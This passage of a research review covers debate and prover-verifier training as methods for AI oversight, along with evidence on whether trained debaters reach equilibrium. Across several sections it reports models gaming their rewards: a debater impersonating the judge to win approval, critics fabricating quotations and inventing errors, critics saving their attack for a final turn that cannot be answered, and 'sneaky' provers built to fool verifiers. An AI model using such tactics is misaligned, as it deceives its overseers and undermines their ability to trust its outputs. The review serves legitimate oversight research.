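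Developers can get some of the benefits of cooperation without sharing rewards. They can sample several replies to the same argument and compare the verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues' branching method does, while still rewarding the responder only for winning. They can also let the responder agree when it finds no flaw, as in a protocol tested in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, but agreeing with a false answer must earn a lower reward than refuting it. Where they know the true answers, they can count mistakes and reward both debaters for avoiding them. The debaters would then learn what the judge accepts on those questions, but the judge may make different errors on questions whose answers nobody knows.

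## What trained language-model debaters have done

Only a few groups have trained language models to win debates and published the results. In most of these experiments, debate rewards made the answers or the judge's verdicts more accurate, but critics also learned to exploit the judge. Nobody has directly measured how close trained debaters come to an equilibrium, so the evidence about convergence is indirect.

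### Self-play with assigned answers

Radhakrishnan (2023) reported in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* that an early attempt to train debaters at Anthropic did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear improvement in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. One copy defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

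The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. They were then trained with two rounds of direct preference optimisation, which samples two speeches from the same position and makes the model more likely to give the one with the higher reward. The reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's answer. Each round added 7,512 pairs of speeches, restarted from the imitating model and trained on all the pairs collected so far. This loosely resembles fictitious play, in which each player responds to the whole history of play, but two rounds are far too few to guarantee anything about equilibrium. The method also penalised distance from the initial model, so each round aimed at a softened best reply, which favours better speeches without always choosing the best one. With the settings used, a speech that earned 0.1 more confidence from the judge than the alternative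 would become about four times as likely relative to it.

On 433 new questions, the final debater beat the imitating model 82.5% of the time. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when the final debater argued both sides. Each pair debated every question twice, with the sides switched, so equally good debaters would each win half the time. The imitating model's exploitability was therefore at least 0.325. The final debater's exploitability is unknown, because Arnesen and colleagues did not report training a new opponent against it. Its win rate was still rising with longer training, so it had probably not reached an equilibrium.

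As a control, they trained a *consultant*, a single model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The judge accepted 36% of the consultant's answers before training and about 50% after, but became no more accurate. The debaters also seem to have relied less on quirks of the judge than the consultants did. When an untrained GPT-4o judged models from different stages of training, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

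However, refutation contributed little, although it is supposed to make lying a losing strategy. The judge was as accurate after debates with only opening speeches as after debates with replies. Averaged over all stages of training, it was right 77% of the time with debates, 75% when it read two consultants' speeches side by side, and 68% with one consultant. Most of the improvement over one consultant therefore came from seeing arguments for both answers. The experiment also can't show whether training favours honesty, because one debater in each pair had to defend a false answer.

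### Debaters that choose their own answers

Kenton and colleagues let Alice choose her own answer, so training could make her answers more or less accurate. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems.

When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval of her solutions kept rising. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in how its work is scored. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. When she trained against Bob, this behaviour did not develop, and her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so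 adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between that result and her peak without him.

The peak rose by only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical analysis overstates confidence in this difference because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The lasting accuracy matters more than the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

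Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each training step used 512 debates about problems from MATH, an older and easier dataset. With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, debate training raised accuracy to between that of a model trained alone on the judge's verdicts and that of a model trained on the correct answers. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model, all three methods performed about equally well.

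That experiment used a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and suspect this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to work within that limit.

### Critics that exploit the judge

In both experiments, the critic earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues told Bob in most runs to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. When they told him to look for the strongest evidence against Alice instead, he learned the same behaviour. This fits the assumption that debaters follow their rewards, but the judge could eventually learn little from Bob's objections about whether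 Alice was wrong.

In early tests without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

They also tested a weaker judge, which had to decide without hidden reasoning and in fewer than fifty words. With this judge, Bob regularly fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the verdicts more accurate, and her own answers were nearly as accurate as with the normal judge. A penalty for false quotations might help further, since a simple program can check whether Alice wrote the quoted words.

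Critics trained by Wells and colleagues behaved similarly, learning to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In debates with four turns, the critic first agreed that the solution appeared correct and then denounced it in the final turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. With the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. Wells and colleagues propose penalising critiques that the other debater can show to be spurious, or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time.

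The solutions nevertheless kept improving. This is possible because training compares the rewards of different solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, its verdicts are of little use, but correct solutions still earn more reward on average. Training can therefore produce the answers the developer wants even though the critic is dishonest and the verdicts are unreliable, but a developer who also relies on the verdicts would be misled.

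Honest persuasion may be harder to learn than attack. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on solutions from a model with fixed weights. Bob learned to classify these solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too unlikely to change its decision.

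Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, critics with fixed weights did no better than having no critic. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a critic with fixed weights may outperform a trained one. If that result holds, debate's practical benefits may not depend on the competition between learners that the equilibrium argument describes.

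### Evidence from debaters without training

Some studies change only the prompts, or sample several outputs and keep the best. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prompted models to debate solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims.

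That condition may hold before training but not after. Their critics could agree and got no reward for attacking, whereas Bob's reward trained him to object whether or not Alice was right. Rebuttals also made no difference in their study, but the trained debaters' rebuttals helped the weaker judge.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and selecting the ones that did best. Selecting on the judge's approval alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. The small gains in accuracy were not statistically significant. Selection is a limited substitute for training, because it can't find behaviour that the original model almost never produces. Chen and colleagues' experiment with noisy judging has the same limitation.

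### Did training settle?

To find out when learning stopped, Kenton and colleagues paired checkpoints of each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, separated by 5% of the run. Later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob for about the first 40% of training, and later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice for about the first 25%. After those points, neither trend was consistent, and there was no clear cycling.

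This is better evidence than a flat win rate. Players who cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, keep adapting to their current opponents, so each slightly later version should do better against the same opponent even if the overall win rate stays level. Here those gains faded, which suggests that both debaters had nearly stopped learning or that the remaining gains were too small to detect. The test could still miss a cycle that was slow or shorter than the gap between checkpoints. Both debaters could also have stopped at a local equilibrium that a new opponent would expose.

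Training reached similar results from several starting points. Four debate runs with different word limits or prompts had similar peak accuracy. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the same peak, so she wasn't stuck at a dishonest equilibrium like the one in the game of honest and evasive answers. But she also recovered without Bob, so the judge's rewards alone were enough to override the instruction. All the runs started from the same weights, and Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. Some effects of the starting point lasted. When the researchers told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge, Alice's accuracy recovered, but Bob kept inventing errors.

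Wells and colleagues suspect that the effects of the starting prompts and weights may fade with more training. This would be true if the debate had only one stable outcome. If it had several, as it can when the settlement for agreeing is too generous, more training would only strengthen the outcome that the starting point favoured.

The learning rate may matter too. Kenton and colleagues set it four times lower for debate than for Alice alone, to keep training stable. Their results therefore come from small updates, and a developer who raised the rate to save time might see different behaviour.

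### New attackers against a verifier

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, reports the closest published experiment to an exploitability test. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. A prompt assigns the prover a "helpful" or "sneaky" role. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. Unlike the judge in the debate experiments, the verifier also learns, and both models' rewards depend on known answers.

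In the theoretical version of this game, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover replies. The Stackelberg equilibria are the cases in which the helpful prover is always correct and convincing, and no prover can make the verifier accept a wrong solution. The proof assumes that the prover can use any deterministic strategy, but no language model can carry out all of them.

In each training round, the verifier and prover restart from their initial weights. The verifier first learns from a mixture of solutions by the original model and the provers from earlier rounds, and the prover then trains against it. The verifier therefore responds to all the earlier provers, as in fictitious play, while the prover responds only to the latest verifier.

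To test the verifiers, the researchers froze them and trained new provers only in the sneaky role. The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4 against verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. When the verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against those from any round after the initial one.

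This is good evidence that training made the verifiers harder to fool, because the new provers didn't share weights with the helpful one. But the result measures how long an attack takes, not how much the attacker can gain, and a longer attack might still succeed. Kirchner and colleagues also say their attacks are far from complete.

The results depended on details that the equilibrium theorem doesn't cover. When the reward ranked correctness above convincingness for the helpful role, and incorrectness above convincingness for the sneaky role, the time needed for a successful attack no longer rose steadily from round to round. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different styles and that the verifier learned to recognise these instead of checking the mathematics. Training was unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier with as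 much compute as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers caution that better settings might fix these problems.

The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to give correct answers. A successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), keeps the solver fixed and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. The paper reports stable training and no loss of accuracy. However, stable training doesn't show that a new attacker would fail, which is what the test with frozen verifiers was designed to check.

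### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, using questions from QuALITY. A stronger language model checked the subclaims. Their main run used a 1-billion-parameter model and lasted up to 100 iterations. The estimator updated in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so the prover received about 20 updates.

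Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the prover's policy barely changed from that of the original model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives and gradient training are structurally mismatched, and that the agents converge to degenerate strategies. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because the prover's policy hardly changes and we can't tell from it where training would eventually lead. Twenty updates are also very few for a protocol in which the incentive for honesty can be tiny.

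The experiment also departed from the theory in two ways. The estimator learned directly from labels for the subclaims, so its reward was not the negative of the prover's. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the main claim, so they could not meet the theorem's condition on how claims are broken down. The failure still shows that small models can't yet supply the calibrated estimates and coherent breakdowns that the protocol needs.

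### Games whose equilibrium researchers can compute

Small games are a cleaner test because researchers can calculate exactly how much a best reply would gain. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one possible bet, a player wins or loses at most two chips per hand. *GARIP* (2026) trains small neural networks on this game with exact payoffs, so sampling noise can't explain their errors. The table shows how exploitable each method's average strategy was.

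| Method | Exploitability in Kuhn poker |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play with exact best replies | 0.043 |
| GARIP, whose reference is a running average of past policies | 0.076 |
| R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash | 0.30 |
| Ordinary gradient self-play | 0.373 |
| MMD, with a fixed reference | 0.54 |

Ordinary self-play remained far from equilibrium even after averaging, which is consistent with the earlier point that the averaging theorem doesn't apply to changes in a network's weights. Self-play with a fixed reference did even worse, as would be expected if the players had approached the equilibrium of the penalised game instead of the original.

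*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* reports results more favourable to gradient training, with R-NaD usually doing worse than ordinary policy gradients. The most likely reason for the difference is tuning, since *Reevaluating* tuned every algorithm's settings, whereas *GARIP* used default settings for its competitors and did not tune R-NaD separately.

In the comparison, one algorithm, which trains each new player against a mixture of earlier ones, found an equilibrium in one game with some random seeds but not others, using the same settings. A single successful training run is therefore weak evidence that the method is reliable. Ranking the algorithms by head-to-head results gave a similar order to ranking them by exploitability. A tournament between independently trained debaters might therefore be a useful substitute when exact exploitability cannot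 be computed, although it could miss a weakness that all of them share.

Language models have also played games of this kind. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) changes the training reward to penalize exploitable play. In Kuhn poker, Google's Gemma 4 scored zero on the paper's measure of exploitability after training only to imitate example play, without reinforcement learning. An exact equilibrium requires bluffing or calling at precise frequencies, such as a third of the time, so the score probably shows only that the test found no weakness, not that none existed.

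After further training, the models earned 0.249 chips per hand. A player at equilibrium can guarantee no more than 1/18 of a chip, so most of this profit must have come from opponents' mistakes. In the paper, methods that train only for payoff can earn more but are easier to exploit. A debater with a high win rate against its usual opponents may also be easy to exploit.

### What nobody has measured

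As of October 2026, no published study reports the exploitability of a trained debater. The attacks on frozen verifiers come closest, but verifiers score solutions rather than argue.

No study has repeated the same debate training with many random seeds to see whether the debaters learn the same behaviour. Researchers also haven't published a comparison of debaters from every stage of a long reinforcement-learning run, which could reveal slow cycles that comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would miss. No study has tested a random mixture of saved checkpoints, even though the guarantees for average play apply to such a mixture.

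Some behaviour that rarely appears in training is also untested. Nobody has reported how often fully trained debaters expose inserted errors, or whether debaters taught to withhold a counterargument start giving it again after further training. For prover-estimator debate, nobody has compared a successful prover's reward with what an honest prover should receive.

Some of these tests are affordable. Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps cost about $250 in their set-up, so training a new opponent for as long as the original debaters would cost roughly the same. Measuring its win rate over 10,000 debates would use about as many debates as 20 training steps.
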